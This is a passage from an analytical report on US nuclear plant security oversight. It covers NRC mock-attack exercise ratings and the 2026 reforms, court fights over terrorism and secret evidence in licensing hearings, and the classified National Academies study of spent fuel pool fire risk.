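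Readers of the public totals also cannot follow a fault over time. After an ineffective exercise, the manual required the NRC to run another one and review the licensee's corrective actions. Inspectors could then consider whether a new problem had appeared or the earlier correction had not worked. The totals don't show which it was, though that would be among the most useful facts for judging a licensee.

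A year without failures can look better than it was. In 2024 no exercise was rated ineffective, but four were indeterminate, so about one in ten did not establish whether the guards could defeat the mock attackers. Inspectors also recorded ten findings in that year's force-on-force inspections, twice as many as in 2025.

### Why a failure was rated Green

The NRC rates inspection findings at power plants as Green, White, Yellow or Red, in rising order of significance. Green, defined as "very low safety or security significance", is a surprising rating for an exercise in which mock attackers destroyed everything they needed to.

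Under the version of the manual that took effect on 1 January 2026, any finding for an ineffective exercise was automatically rated Green, whether the attackers won narrowly or met almost no resistance. The colour therefore did not show how serious the failure was. The NRC had treated this chapter of the manual as Official Use Only until revising it in September 2025, so the public could not read the rule behind the ratings for most of the period since 2018.

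There is a reasonable argument for not giving every failure a high rating. Artificial features of a mock attack, such as pauses and simulated explosions, can make the guards lose a fight they might have won. One loss also doesn't prove that a plant's whole defence is poor. Even after a Green rating, the NRC still had to return for another exercise. Inspectors could assess other faults they found, such as inadequate target sets, through a separate process that allowed higher ratings.

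But these arguments support judging each failure on its circumstances. An automatic Green gives a serious failure the same lenient rating as an unlucky one. The NRC also tells Congress that all the ineffective exercises "resulted in Green findings", which a reader would naturally find reassuring, but it does not explain that the manual by then allowed no other colour.

The public ratings of individual plants disclose even less. In 2004 the commissioners told staff to "make no information publicly available" about security performance, according to the NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Staff removed the security assessments from the website that August. In 2011 the commissioners agreed to bring security findings back into the overall ratings, with limits on what the public could see.

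Today a plant's public entry shows only whether a security finding is Green or "greater-than-Green". The NRC does not say whether a greater-than-Green finding is White, Yellow or Red, because it does not want to direct attackers to a weak plant. A plant whose guards lost a whole target set in a mock attack therefore looks the same as one with a minor lapse in access control. Power plants received 57 Green security findings in 2025, and the public ratings do not show which came from failed exercises.

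### The end of "effective" and "ineffective"

In the February 2026 paper on security inspections, King proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective". A lost exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself. The licensee would enter any weakness into its own corrective action system, and the NRC would check a sample of the corrections during routine inspections. Inspectors could still issue findings for other deficiencies they saw. In instructions to staff dated 2 April, the commissioners approved the change.

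NRC staff argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over the scenarios. This is plausible, because a licensee that expects a formal finding if its guards lose has a reason to argue for an easier attack and less reason to try a defence that might not work. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that without labels both sides concentrate on what they can learn. The industry told the NRC that the change would promote "a more constructive oversight model".

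Saving time was a weak reason for the change. The staff estimated that it would save about two hours of documentation per case, and ineffective exercises have averaged one a year.

King's list of drawbacks acknowledged that the public might perceive licensees as less accountable for correcting their deficiencies. That understates the problem, because licensees are in fact less accountable in some ways. The old rule required the NRC to return and retest the guards after an ineffective exercise. King's paper describes follow-up through "normal inspection sampling", which means that inspectors may not check every correction. A report that a licensee has retrained its guards is also weaker evidence than seeing them defeat a mock attack.

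King told the commissioners that the annual report to Congress would also need a new format, since the NRC would no longer determine formal outcomes. The NRC issued the new exercise procedure on 5 June 2026 (*Change Notice 26-026*, 2026), so the report covering 2026 will probably be the first in the new format. The table above may therefore cover the last complete cycle for which the public can count failures.

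Section 170D still requires the NRC to describe the result of each evaluation to the congressional committees. Even without the labels, the NRC could also keep publishing a count, because inspectors will still see whether the mock attackers destroyed a whole target set. An attacker would learn no more from that number than from the totals the NRC has published for years.

### From testing to observing

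The NRC cut the number of its own exercises at each site from three to two in 2014, and from two to one in January 2026, when it added a closer inspection of an exercise that the licensee runs. King's paper recommended going back to two NRC exercises in a single visit. One exercise may end quickly, involve few guards or test only a narrow kind of attack, and if something spoils it, the inspectors have nothing else to judge by. Some in the industry objected that going back to two would increase oversight, and the commissioners kept the number at one.

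Fewer exercises also make the national totals less informative. If the NRC runs 33 exercises in a year and no plant fails, the underlying failure rate could still be as high as about 11 percent, on the same assumptions as before. With 18 exercises, it could be nearly 19 percent.

NRC staff also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as using an unattended opening, a narrow pathway that crosses a security boundary. Inspectors will assess such routes in other ways. This change, along with a cap on how much of the DBT an exercise can combine, will make the tests narrower. In a background document attached to King's paper, NRC staff wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans", so inspectors may miss some flaws in unattended openings without a mock attack.

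Licensees that choose to write their own scenarios in the 2026–2028 cycle will still have to use targets and lines of attack that the NRC selects. A larger change follows that cycle, when licensees will run the exercises and the NRC will only observe. King had not recommended this change, and the commissioners added it themselves. NEI, the industry's trade association, had asked the NRC in July 2025 to eliminate the exercises it leads. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to King's paper, but the paper did not include this change.

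In a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman called the future exercises a "stage-managed event" that the NRC could only watch, and argued that the potential conflict of interest violates the NRC's mandate from Congress. The legal claim is difficult to prove, because section 170D requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts only "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate". A court would probably give the commissioners considerable discretion under that wording.

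The practical objection is stronger. NRC staff describe three protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises the agency leads:

- The mock attackers are independent of the plant.
- The NRC supplies standard laser equipment for recording hits.
- NRC inspectors write the scenarios.

None of these applies when the NRC observes a licensee's own exercise. The first was already weaker than it sounds, because NEI manages one of the two teams of mock attackers and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other, although NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both teams. A plant that chose its own attackers, equipment and scenario could make the test easier in many small ways, and an observer might not notice them all.

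Exercises run by licensees can produce embarrassing results, at least when outsiders help to plan them. Jackson told Markey that the NRC never ran the drills of the 1990s. Licensees supplied both the guards and the mock attackers, while the NRC and its contractor observed. Beforehand, the NRC's team worked with the licensee on the scenarios and looked for the most vulnerable equipment. The drills exposed weaknesses at 27 plants.

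Jack Wallace, the security manager at California's San Onofre plant, told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that the plant's own drills were like a practice session and the NRC's evaluation was like "the big game". The NRC's team might run five or six scenarios where the plant ran one or two, and it "brought a new set of eyes". His account is persuasive because he worked for the industry and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of being tested.

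How independent the exercises remain will depend on a plan that NRC staff must give the commissioners by June 2028. Groom told Nuclear News that the NRC would never give up all control and would still pick the target. If the plan also has NRC inspectors choose the line of attack and approve the mock attackers, the exercises could resemble those of the 1990s. If it leaves these choices to the licensee, Lyman's description will be close to the truth.

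The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw "significant declines or adverse trends" in licensees' performance. To see a trend, staff need results they can compare from year to year. The outcome labels were a simple way to make that comparison, and staff will have to find another measure. Unless the NRC publishes it, neither the plants' neighbours nor most members of Congress will know whether performance is getting worse.

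## Terrorism and secret evidence in licensing hearings

Residents cannot demand the result of a mock attack on a nearby plant, but they can challenge the plant's licence. A licensing hearing is one of the few places where the NRC and a company must defend a decision with evidence. Because much of the security evidence is secret, citizens' groups have spent years litigating whether they may raise terrorism at all and whether anyone on their side may see the documents.

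### How a group challenges a licence

The Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing decision. When a company applies for a licence, the NRC publishes a notice, and objectors can file a written request for a hearing. They must show that they have a stake in the outcome and submit at least one acceptable "contention", a specific claim that something is wrong with the application. A panel of three administrative judges, called an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, decides whether to grant the request. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision and then go to a federal court of appeals.

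A contention needs a factual or legal basis, supporting references and expert opinion, and enough information to show a genuine dispute. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel called these rules "specific and demanding" and noted that they require far less of the NRC, which need only give a timely decision. Judge Sidney Thomas, who wrote the opinion, later dissented in part over aircraft attacks.

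A group can meet the requirements on most subjects by studying the application, but to challenge security it has to describe precisely what is wrong with a plan it has not seen. It also cannot argue that the rules are too weak, because licensing boards do not hear challenges to NRC regulations. It may claim that a plant could not defeat the design basis threat (DBT), but not that the DBT is too small.

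### The casks at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) applied to store spent fuel in dry casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. It expected to run out of storage space in 2006, so it planned to put up to 140 casks on seven concrete pads. In July 2002 San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a private citizen asked for a hearing on how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the surroundings.

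They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. If an agency expects significant effects, it must write a full environmental impact statement. Otherwise, it can write a shorter environmental assessment explaining why it doesn't expect them. Agencies must also inform the public that they have considered the environmental harm, but NEPA does not prohibit harmful projects.

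The commissioners rejected the terrorism contention in 2003 for four reasons they had given in December 2002 in a case about a proposed storage site in Utah. In October 2003 the NRC published a 26-page assessment that found no significant impact. California's energy commission had asked how the cask layout took account of sabotage. NRC staff replied that details of security measures were Safeguards Information.

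On 2 June 2006 the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the commissioners' reasons. One was that an attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a licence. The court asked instead whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative", and Judge Thomas found it hard to reconcile that description with the NRC's conduct. The agency was carrying out a "top to bottom" security review against the same threat, and it had required plants to prepare for a design basis threat since 1977.

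The commissioners had also argued that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, so studying one would be meaningless. Thomas answered that officials can examine likely weapons, weak points and releases of radioactive material without knowing that probability. The NRC had itself recommended this approach in 1983, when it proposed using expert judgement for accidents on which there was little data, including those caused by sabotage.

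The commissioners also argued that NEPA does not require a "worst-case" analysis. The judges agreed about the law but thought the commissioners had misdescribed the request. The groups wanted a study of the range of effects an attack would probably have, rather than the most extreme one.

Finally, the commissioners had argued that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security information. In response, Thomas relied on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), a Supreme Court case about a Navy site that could store nuclear weapons. He took it to mean that an agency may have to carry out an environmental review even when it cannot publish the results. Even if secrecy keeps residents from reading an analysis, officials can still do one, and residents can still submit what they know.

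The court sent the case back without telling the NRC what procedure to use. The Department of Justice's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* records PG&E's request for Supreme Court review, which the justices denied.

### The closed hearing that the NRC refused

The NRC published a supplementary assessment in August 2007. Its staff had considered "plausible" attacks, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft, and estimated that the nearest resident would receive a radiation dose of less than 5 rem, which is the most that an American nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. The dose would be low, they said, because the casks are strong, the fuel does not disperse easily, and the site's location and low profile make it a difficult target for an airliner. They concluded again that there would be no significant impact.

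The staff withheld which attacks they had modelled and how much radioactive material they assumed each would release. These assumptions largely determine the dose. A reader could see that the estimated dose was under 5 rem, but not whether the staff had left out an attack that would have produced a much larger one.

Mothers for Peace suspected from the small dose that the staff had not considered an attack that would set fire to the fuel and its zirconium cladding inside a canister, contaminating a wide area. To find out, it asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine the secret studies under protection.

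The commissioners refused to hold a hearing on the choice of attacks, because it would require "substantial disclosure of classified and safeguards information". They thought the risks of disclosure outweighed the benefits even under a protective order. They did let the group use an index and the public record to dispute which documents were exempt from disclosure, and argue about contaminated land and non-fatal illness.

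The same three judges ruled for the NRC in February 2011. In the second *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Thomas (2011) reasoned that NEPA contains no right to a hearing and leaves disclosure to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Atomic Energy Act does give a right to a hearing but does not specify what the hearing must include. Thomas acknowledged that the NRC might have procedures for a closed hearing and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the necessary clearances. But no statute or regulation required a closed hearing, so the decision belonged to the NRC.

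The judges also accepted that the NRC had considered the fire scenario. Its staff had told the commissioners that they were familiar with such scenarios, which did not change the conclusion. The commissioners promised to check the staff's analysis. So the agency considered the group's evidence, as the 2006 ruling required, but the group was criticising that same agency's work and no other body assessed the evidence.

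The NRC had relied on three FOIA exemptions, including Exemption 2, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Milner* the following month. Mothers for Peace had not contested the exemptions, and the NRC could still have relied on the other two.

### The opposite answer at Oyster Creek

On 31 March 2009, between the two Diablo Canyon rulings, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided that the NRC did not have to study terrorism under NEPA at all. New Jersey's environmental department had challenged a 20-year licence renewal for the Oyster Creek plant because the NRC had not analysed an attack by aircraft.

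In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Jane Roth (2009) gave two independent grounds for the decision, one of which was causation. The Supreme Court had held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. For an aircraft attack to follow from renewing a licence, terrorists would have to commit a crime, and the agencies responsible for stopping them would have to fail. The NRC does not control the airspace. Roth compared the case to one in which her court had refused to hold fertiliser makers responsible for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

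The other ground was that the NRC had already analyzed the risk of sabotage. In a 1996 study of all plants, it had concluded that sabotage would release no more radioactive material than a severe accident with an internal cause. Roth found that New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary and had not shown how the NRC could study the risk more meaningfully.

The causation argument is more persuasive for aircraft than for ground attacks, because the NRC controls how many guards a plant must have and what they must be able to defeat. Roth's reliance on the criminal's independent choice would cover both. But that reasoning is broad, since every attack in the DBT also depends on a criminal's choice, and the NRC does not treat those attacks as beyond its responsibility. Roth answered that taking precautions against a risk does not by itself create a duty to study it under NEPA.

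The second ground is hard to contest because challengers have to show that an attack could be worse than an accident, or that a better analysis is possible, while the most relevant studies are secret. New Jersey's government, which has its own engineers, could not do this, although Roth noted that the state could have asked for a waiver of the general finding and had not.

Roth pointed out that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility and Oyster Creek an existing one, but also disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the result as a split between the circuits. The government's duty to study an attack has therefore depended on a plant's location, because the NRC has maintained that NEPA does not require it to consider terrorism outside the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

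The Ninth Circuit has since applied its rule to other agencies. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), it held that the Navy had to address terrorism in its review of a redevelopment in downtown San Diego, and that the Navy had done so adequately. A year later, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court found that the Navy had violated NEPA by withholding appendices to an environmental statement, but treated the error as harmless.

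### Plutonium fuel at Catawba

The NRC had already held a closed security hearing when it refused one for Diablo Canyon. The earlier hearing concerned Duke Energy's February 2003 request to test four assemblies of mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The test was part of an agreement with Russia to dispose of plutonium from nuclear weapons. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a citizens' group, challenged the plan. In a statement from the group, Edwin Lyman said the test fuel would contain about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 10 to 20 bombs.

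Until the fuel was in the reactor, Catawba would count as a site with enough plutonium for a weapon and would have to meet stricter rules against theft. Duke asked for exemptions from some of these rules, including requirements for physical barriers, searches and a specially trained response team. It described its alternative arrangements in a submission designated as Safeguards Information.

The league hired Lyman as its expert and Diane Curran, who also represented Mothers for Peace, as its lawyer. Both had security clearances. In December 2003 the licensing board issued a protective order, and Curran and Lyman examined Duke's submission after signing promises not to disclose what they read. The NRC staff did not object. Curran and Lyman could not tell the league some of what they now knew about the plant's security.

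The league then asked for the secret details of the orders the NRC had sent to power plants in 2003, including the revised DBT. It argued that without them it could only make a "sheer guess" at the standard Duke's plan had to meet. The board agreed, but on 18 February 2004 the commissioners overruled it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004), a challenger has a need to know a document only if it is "indispensable", and wanting it for context is not enough.

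The commissioners reasoned that the case concerned only the extra protection that the plutonium required, since everyone could assume that Catawba met the general requirements and Duke had not asked to be excused from the 2003 orders. That is a coherent way to limit a case, but the value of extra protection depends on the protection already in place. An expert who does not know how many attackers the existing guards can stop will find it hard to judge whether a few more guards are enough to protect a bomb's worth of plutonium.

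The commissioners also gave general instructions to licensing boards. NRC staff should decide first whether a challenger needs a document, and boards should give "considerable deference" to their judgement. If a board overrules the staff, it should release as little as possible, preferably a redacted version, and only to cleared representatives. The commissioners argued that every additional reader makes an accidental leak more likely, even if all are trustworthy. But the staff were also a party to the case and opposed the league's requests, so the commissioners were telling boards to defer to a party about what its opponent could see.

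According to the licensing board, the staff then refused to hand over documents, arguing that nothing in the record established Lyman as a security expert. The board accepted him as one, and Vietti-Cook recorded that the commissioners upheld that ruling in July 2004. In August the board overruled Duke and gave the league two documents from the plant's security plan (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, *Memorandum and Order*, 2004). It later upheld the staff's refusal to disclose the newest revision of the plan.

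In October the commissioners reversed another board ruling, which would have given the league two classified documents. They wrote that there was "no rational reason for Catawba to have a significantly different level of security". The league complained that this settled the case before the hearing. The commissioners denied this in a further *Memorandum and Order* (2004), issued in December, saying they had decided only whether the documents were relevant. They also pointed out that the fuel was a poor target for thieves, because plutonium made up less than 6 percent of its weight and each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds.

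The denial is not wholly convincing. The commissioners had left the adequacy of Duke's specific measures to the board, but the board's members worked under the commissioners and now knew their view of the underlying question. This is hard to avoid in disputes over access, because deciding whether a document is indispensable requires forming a view of the case.

The hearing took place over four days in January 2005 and was closed even to the league's own officials. One of them, Louis Zeller, told a reporter that the league had been dealing with "the law firm of Block, Stall and Fudgeit", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*.

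The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board approved the exemptions on 10 March, subject to four conditions. It sealed its decision and published a redacted version, *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005), five weeks later. The published text shows that Duke had to hold exercises against an attempted theft before the fuel arrived, and had to write down its procedures for receiving and storing the fuel. Another condition applies to all persons at the plant, "including all security officers", but what it requires of them is redacted.

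The league also won an argument about the published rule on theft, which describes a small group able to operate as "two or more teams". Duke and the NRC staff argued that a licensee could comply by preparing for two. The board held that Duke had to prepare both for two teams and for more than two. The argument depended on the word "or" in a public regulation, so nobody needed a clearance to make it, but it came up in a closed hearing about how many attackers the guards might face.

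The Catawba case shows that a lawyer and an expert with security clearances can test security evidence and persuade judges to demand more of a licensee. It also shows how much effort this takes, as the board's decision lists 20 of its own rulings and six by the commissioners on sensitive information and related disputes. The NRC staff granted Duke's licence amendment on 3 March, a week before the board reached its decision.

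### The licence that German courts annulled

German judges dealt differently with evidence they could not see. In 2003 Germany's radiation protection office licensed a store for spent fuel casks at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant, and a resident sued. The main questions were whether the store could withstand the deliberate crash of a very large airliner, such as an Airbus A380, and an attack with modern anti-tank weapons. The office withheld parts of its analysis as secret.

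In June 2013 the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig annulled the licence. It found that the office had not shown that it had investigated and assessed the attacks properly, and without the withheld files the judges could not confirm that the protection was sufficient. The court did not find that the store was unsafe. The annulment became final in January 2015, when the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal.

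The important difference from Diablo Canyon is that secrecy in Schleswig counted against the government, which had to prove its case with whatever it was willing to disclose. In Diablo Canyon, the secrecy of the studies counted against the residents because the Ninth Circuit accepted the NRC staff's assurance that they had considered the fire. German law allowed separate judges to inspect withheld files in private, but only to decide whether the secrecy was justified. The judges hearing the case could not use the files.

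The annulment gave the authorities a strong reason to disclose more, but people living near Brunsbüttel still did not learn what was in the files. The state government also ordered the casks to stay where they were, because they had nowhere else to go. In 2021 the German parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to confirm that the authorities, rather than the courts, are mainly responsible for judging what protection against attack is necessary. This made it harder for a court to annul another licence on the same grounds.

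### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court held that judges should give agencies substantial deference on how far a review must reach, and that the agency approving an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of drilling and refining elsewhere.

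*Seven County* did not mention terrorism or overrule the Diablo Canyon cases, but it weakens the 2006 ruling, in which Thomas treated the reach of NEPA as mainly a legal question and gave the NRC little deference. It also supports Roth's emphasis on what an agency can control. Mothers for Peace could still answer that oil wells are separate projects from a railway, while an attack on a cask store would damage the facility that the NRC had licensed. The 2006 ruling remains a precedent in the western states until the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court decides the point. If anything, *Seven County* strengthens the 2011 ruling, which already deferred to the NRC.

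Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to revise its environmental regulations and to streamline its public hearings. New regulations can shorten the time allowed for each step of a hearing, but they cannot abolish the right to a hearing, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act, and they cannot by themselves overturn a court's interpretation of NEPA. At Catawba, 13 months passed between the protective order and the closed hearing, and the parties spent much of that time arguing over who could read what. Groups that need protected documents would therefore lose the most from tighter deadlines, unless the NRC also decided requests for access faster.

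## The dispute over spent fuel pools and the classified National Academies study

The legal disputes over Diablo Canyon and Brunsbüttel concerned spent fuel in dry casks, but fuel that is still too hot for casks has to stay in pools. In 2003 a group of scientists argued that plant operators were packing these pools so tightly that a loss of water could contaminate more land than Chernobyl. The NRC replied partly by citing studies that outsiders could not read. Congress then asked the National Academies, a private scientific body it charters to advise the government, to examine the evidence. The Academies sent Congress a classified report in July 2004, but needed almost nine more months to agree with the NRC on a public one.

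### How a drained pool could burn

Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Several days after a reactor shuts down, a tonne of its fuel still gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat, which falls to 2 or 3 kilowatts after five years. If a pool's cooling system fails, the water usually takes days to boil down to the fuel, so operators have time to add more. A sudden loss of water is more dangerous because the exposed fuel heats up, and if it gets hot enough, the cladding can burst and catch fire. The smoke would carry caesium-137, a radioactive metal that contaminates land for decades.

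Pools originally held fuel in open racks. Because the country had nowhere else to put its spent fuel, the NRC let licensees switch to racks that hold about five times as much. These racks enclose each fuel assembly in a metal box whose walls absorb neutrons to prevent a chain reaction, but the boxes also obstruct the air that would have to cool the fuel if the water drained away. In a 1979 study for the NRC, Sandia National Laboratories found that fuel in a drained, densely packed pool would probably ignite even a year after leaving the reactor. In open racks in a well-ventilated building, air could cool fuel that had left the reactor only five days earlier.

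### The proposal to move older fuel

*Reducing the Hazards from Stored Spent Power-Reactor Fuel in the United States* (Alvarez, Beyea and colleagues, 2003) based its argument on published studies, many of them the NRC's own, and added calculations of how fallout would spread downwind. Its eight authors included Lyman, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and Allison Macfarlane, who later chaired the NRC.

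They estimated that a typical pool contained 35 million curies of caesium-137, while Chernobyl had released about 2 million. They did not know how much of it a fire would release, so they used a range of 10 to 100 percent from an earlier study for the NRC. At the low end, the fire would heavily contaminate 3,500 to 6,000 square kilometres, at least five times the area that Chernobyl contaminated to the same level. Living there for ten years would add about one percentage point to a person's risk of dying of cancer. At the high end, the area would be 45,000 to 50,000 square kilometres. A 1997 study for the NRC had put the economic cost of a pool fire at $117 billion to $566 billion.

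The authors proposed moving fuel into dry casks five years after it left the reactor. Moving about 35,000 tonnes over a decade would cost $3.5 billion to $7 billion, or less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour generated from that fuel. The transfer would cut the caesium in an average pool by about three quarters and make room for open racks. Attackers could still damage a cask, but they would have to breach many casks to release as much as one burning pool.

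Nobody knew how to calculate the probability of an attack, so the paper calculated how likely a fire would have to be to justify the expense. A 0.7 percent chance of one fire at any American pool over 30 years would be enough if the fire released all of the pool's caesium (0.7 percent of $566 billion is about $4 billion). If it released a tenth, the chance would have to be about 5 percent. The lower figure was roughly at the top of the range that NRC staff had estimated for accidents alone, which was two chances in a million per reactor per year, or about 0.6 percent for 103 reactors over 30 years.

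The paper acknowledged that it considered generic pools and mostly assumed that the racks and the building would survive whatever drained the water. It called for more analysis of every proposal. The authors accepted that some specific weaknesses should remain confidential, but thought their paper showed that people could debate the remedies in public.

### The NRC's four objections

The journal invited the NRC to respond and printed the *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Review* (2003) with a reply from the paper's authors. NRC chairman Diaz (2003) had sent the review to the editor in August with a letter saying it made its case "within the constraints of discussing classified activities". NRC staff found the paper far too pessimistic in four ways.

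| NRC's objection | NRC's correction | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| The paper did not justify its probabilities of a successful attack | Earlier assumptions about an airliner piercing a pool wall were too pessimistic "by orders of magnitude" | Little, because the new results were classified and the work was unfinished |
| It overestimated the radioactive release | Earlier release estimates were probably about ten times too high | That the old range was an assumption, but not the new analysis |
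| It overestimated the damage | The costs were 5 to 10 times too high, because the 1997 study used a site with an unusually dense population | The site's population and the study's other assumptions |
| It underestimated the cost of moving the fuel | The true cost was at least twice as high | Only the types of expense, because the NRC gave no breakdown |

The objection about probabilities rested partly on a misreading of the paper, which gave 0.7 percent as a break-even point rather than a forecast. But the case for the proposal depends on the real probability being at least that high, and the paper could not show that it was.

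The objection about damage was the easiest for outsiders to confirm. The 1997 study had also assumed releases of 8 to 80 million curies, more than twice the paper's range of 3.5 to 35 million, so its cost estimates did not match the fire the paper described.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on the secret work. Doubling the cost and dividing the damage by 5 to 10 raises the break-even probability from 0.7 percent to between 7 and 14 percent. Readers could debate both of those corrections, but a third, that the release would be only a tenth as large, they had to take on trust from the agency whose policy the paper criticised. With the smaller release, the paper's break-even probability is 5 percent, and the first two corrections raise it to between 50 and 100 percent. The proposal would then be worth its cost only if a major pool fire was more likely than not in the next 30 years.

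### What the committee could see

In late 2003 Congress directed the NRC to commission a classified study from the National Academies within six months and an unclassified summary within twelve. The Academies' *Executive Summary* attributes the request to conflicting public claims about the pools. The NRC and the Department of Homeland Security sponsored the study, so the NRC was helping to pay for a review of its own position.

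The committee, chaired by the geophysicist Louis Lanzerotti, had 15 members, including a retired NRC official. According to the National Academies, von Hippel and one of his co-authors spoke in open session at its first meeting, and the NRC gave classified briefings the next day. The draft's reviewers included von Hippel, Macfarlane and Richard Meserve, Diaz's predecessor as NRC chairman. Readers who had to rely on the committee's judgement could at least see that it had not excluded the NRC's critics.

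The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) is the printed edition of the public report. The council is the Academies' operating arm and is unrelated to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the same initials. The committee said that the NRC and Sandia had mostly responded well to its many requests, often at short notice. But most of the NRC's studies were unfinished, so members had to judge them from presentations and conversations, though they thought they could still reach sound conclusions.

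The committee found some of the information it asked for "impossible to obtain", in the National Research Council's words, and gave the design basis threat as an example. Members raised the matter with the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 2005, and the commission's staff supplied more information on 18 February. By then, seven months had passed since the committee finished its classified report, and it had held its last listed meeting on the public version in January.

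The committee also left out some subjects, including how guards would respond to an attack and what its suggested improvements would cost. It recommended that an independent organisation assess the security measures. The NRC agreed that independent assessment was desirable, but pointed to reviewers it already had, including its inspector general, two advisory committees and the GAO.

Another Academies committee, which studied nuclear waste transport, had less access to information. Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Waste Transport Considered Safe; Challenges Remain* (2006) reported that the committee could not examine the security of shipments at all because the information was classified or restricted.

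### The quarrel over publication

The NRC wrote to the Academies in September 2004 with its disagreements over the classified report. On 12 November the Academies asked the NRC to review a public version, according to the NRC's *NAS Document* (2004). *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* (Wald, 2005) reports that an NRC official told the New York Times the difficulty was "aggregation", which was the mosaic argument again. The draft contained no secret facts, so the Academies could not meet the objection by deleting one.

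In March 2005 both sides took the dispute to Congress. The Academies sent lawmakers their version, which left out the classified information but kept some sensitive safety details. On 14 March Diaz sent six congressional leaders a report that answered the committee's findings one by one. The NRC (2005) maintained that the drafts it had reviewed were "inappropriate for public release", that the committee had considered unreasonable scenarios, and that some of the committee's recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. It cited as an example the finding that moving fuel into casks earlier "would be prudent".

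The Academies could not publish their report to show what they had found. Their executive officer, William Colglazier, could only tell Wald that the NRC's description was incomplete and therefore "less than accurate". Von Hippel, who had reviewed the study and thought it did not go nearly far enough in urging dry storage, found the NRC's account "peculiar".

The NRC's own document shows that Colglazier's criticism had merit. Its later pages include the finding that the NRC "might determine" that earlier movement would be prudent at some plants, depending on the results of plant-by-plant analysis. Diaz's covering letter had left out that condition.

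The same document printed all of the committee's findings except Finding 3B, with some details removed, while the NRC was still objecting to the Academies' draft. The draft was much longer than its list of findings, so the NRC may have been worried about the supporting analysis. Still, the study became public about three weeks after the NRC's criticism of it.

Campaigners suspected a motive other than security. In *Coalition decries withholding of report damaging to nuclear industry groups* (2005), the North Carolina group NC WARN and its allies complained that the NRC had repeatedly sought revisions while "citing 'security'". The delay is consistent with that suspicion, but it could also have come from a cautious agency applying a test with no clear stopping point.

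The NRC sent the Academies a new review on 29 March, the same day that Representative Markey urged the NRC in a letter to drop its objections. The two staffs met on 30 March, the day Wald's article appeared, and reached an agreement. Two days later, the NRC wrote to another congressman that it regretted how long the matter had taken. The Academies published the report on 6 April. In the NRC's press release, Diaz said the challenge had been to balance the public's right to know against the duty to protect information useful to terrorists.

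In May the NRC told Markey that the published report contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version it had reviewed. Either a few changes had solved the aggregation problem or the NRC had decided the risk was acceptable. Neither explanation suggests that the draft needed months of negotiation.

### What the public report said

The public report contains every finding and recommendation in the classified one, though the National Research Council says that the committee reworded some slightly and removed other details. The National Academies' *Summary for Congress* gives the main conclusions:

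- Successful terrorist attacks on pools are difficult but possible.
- If an attack started a cladding fire that spread through the pool, it could release large amounts of radioactive material.
- Rearranging the fuel and installing water sprays could probably make a fire less likely.
- Casks have inherent security advantages, but only older fuel can go into them.
- Terrorists would find it difficult to steal enough spent fuel for a significant dirty bomb.

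The committee agreed with Alvarez and colleagues about the danger of a fire but did not endorse their proposal to speed up the move to casks. Congress had not asked it to consider this, and it thought that more engineering and cost-benefit studies should come first. It favoured promptly rearranging the fuel in the pools. Nuclear Engineering International quoted its view that all plants could probably do this cheaply, quickly and with little radiation exposure for workers. The NRC had already advised licensees in July 2004 to consider rearranging their fuel.

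Readers of the public report could follow its argument about heat and cladding, but not its argument about attacks. Lanzerotti said the classified version contained details of the air and ground attacks and the committee's assumptions about what terrorists could do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Threat Is Seen at Nuclear Reactors* (2005). Readers therefore could not tell whether a "possible" attack was one that a small group might carry out or one that needed extraordinary skill and luck.

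Readers also could not find out which plants had the most vulnerable pools, partly because of secrecy and partly because the committee had not studied the plants individually. The committee asked the NRC to study each plant, and the NRC said it was already working on this with licensees.

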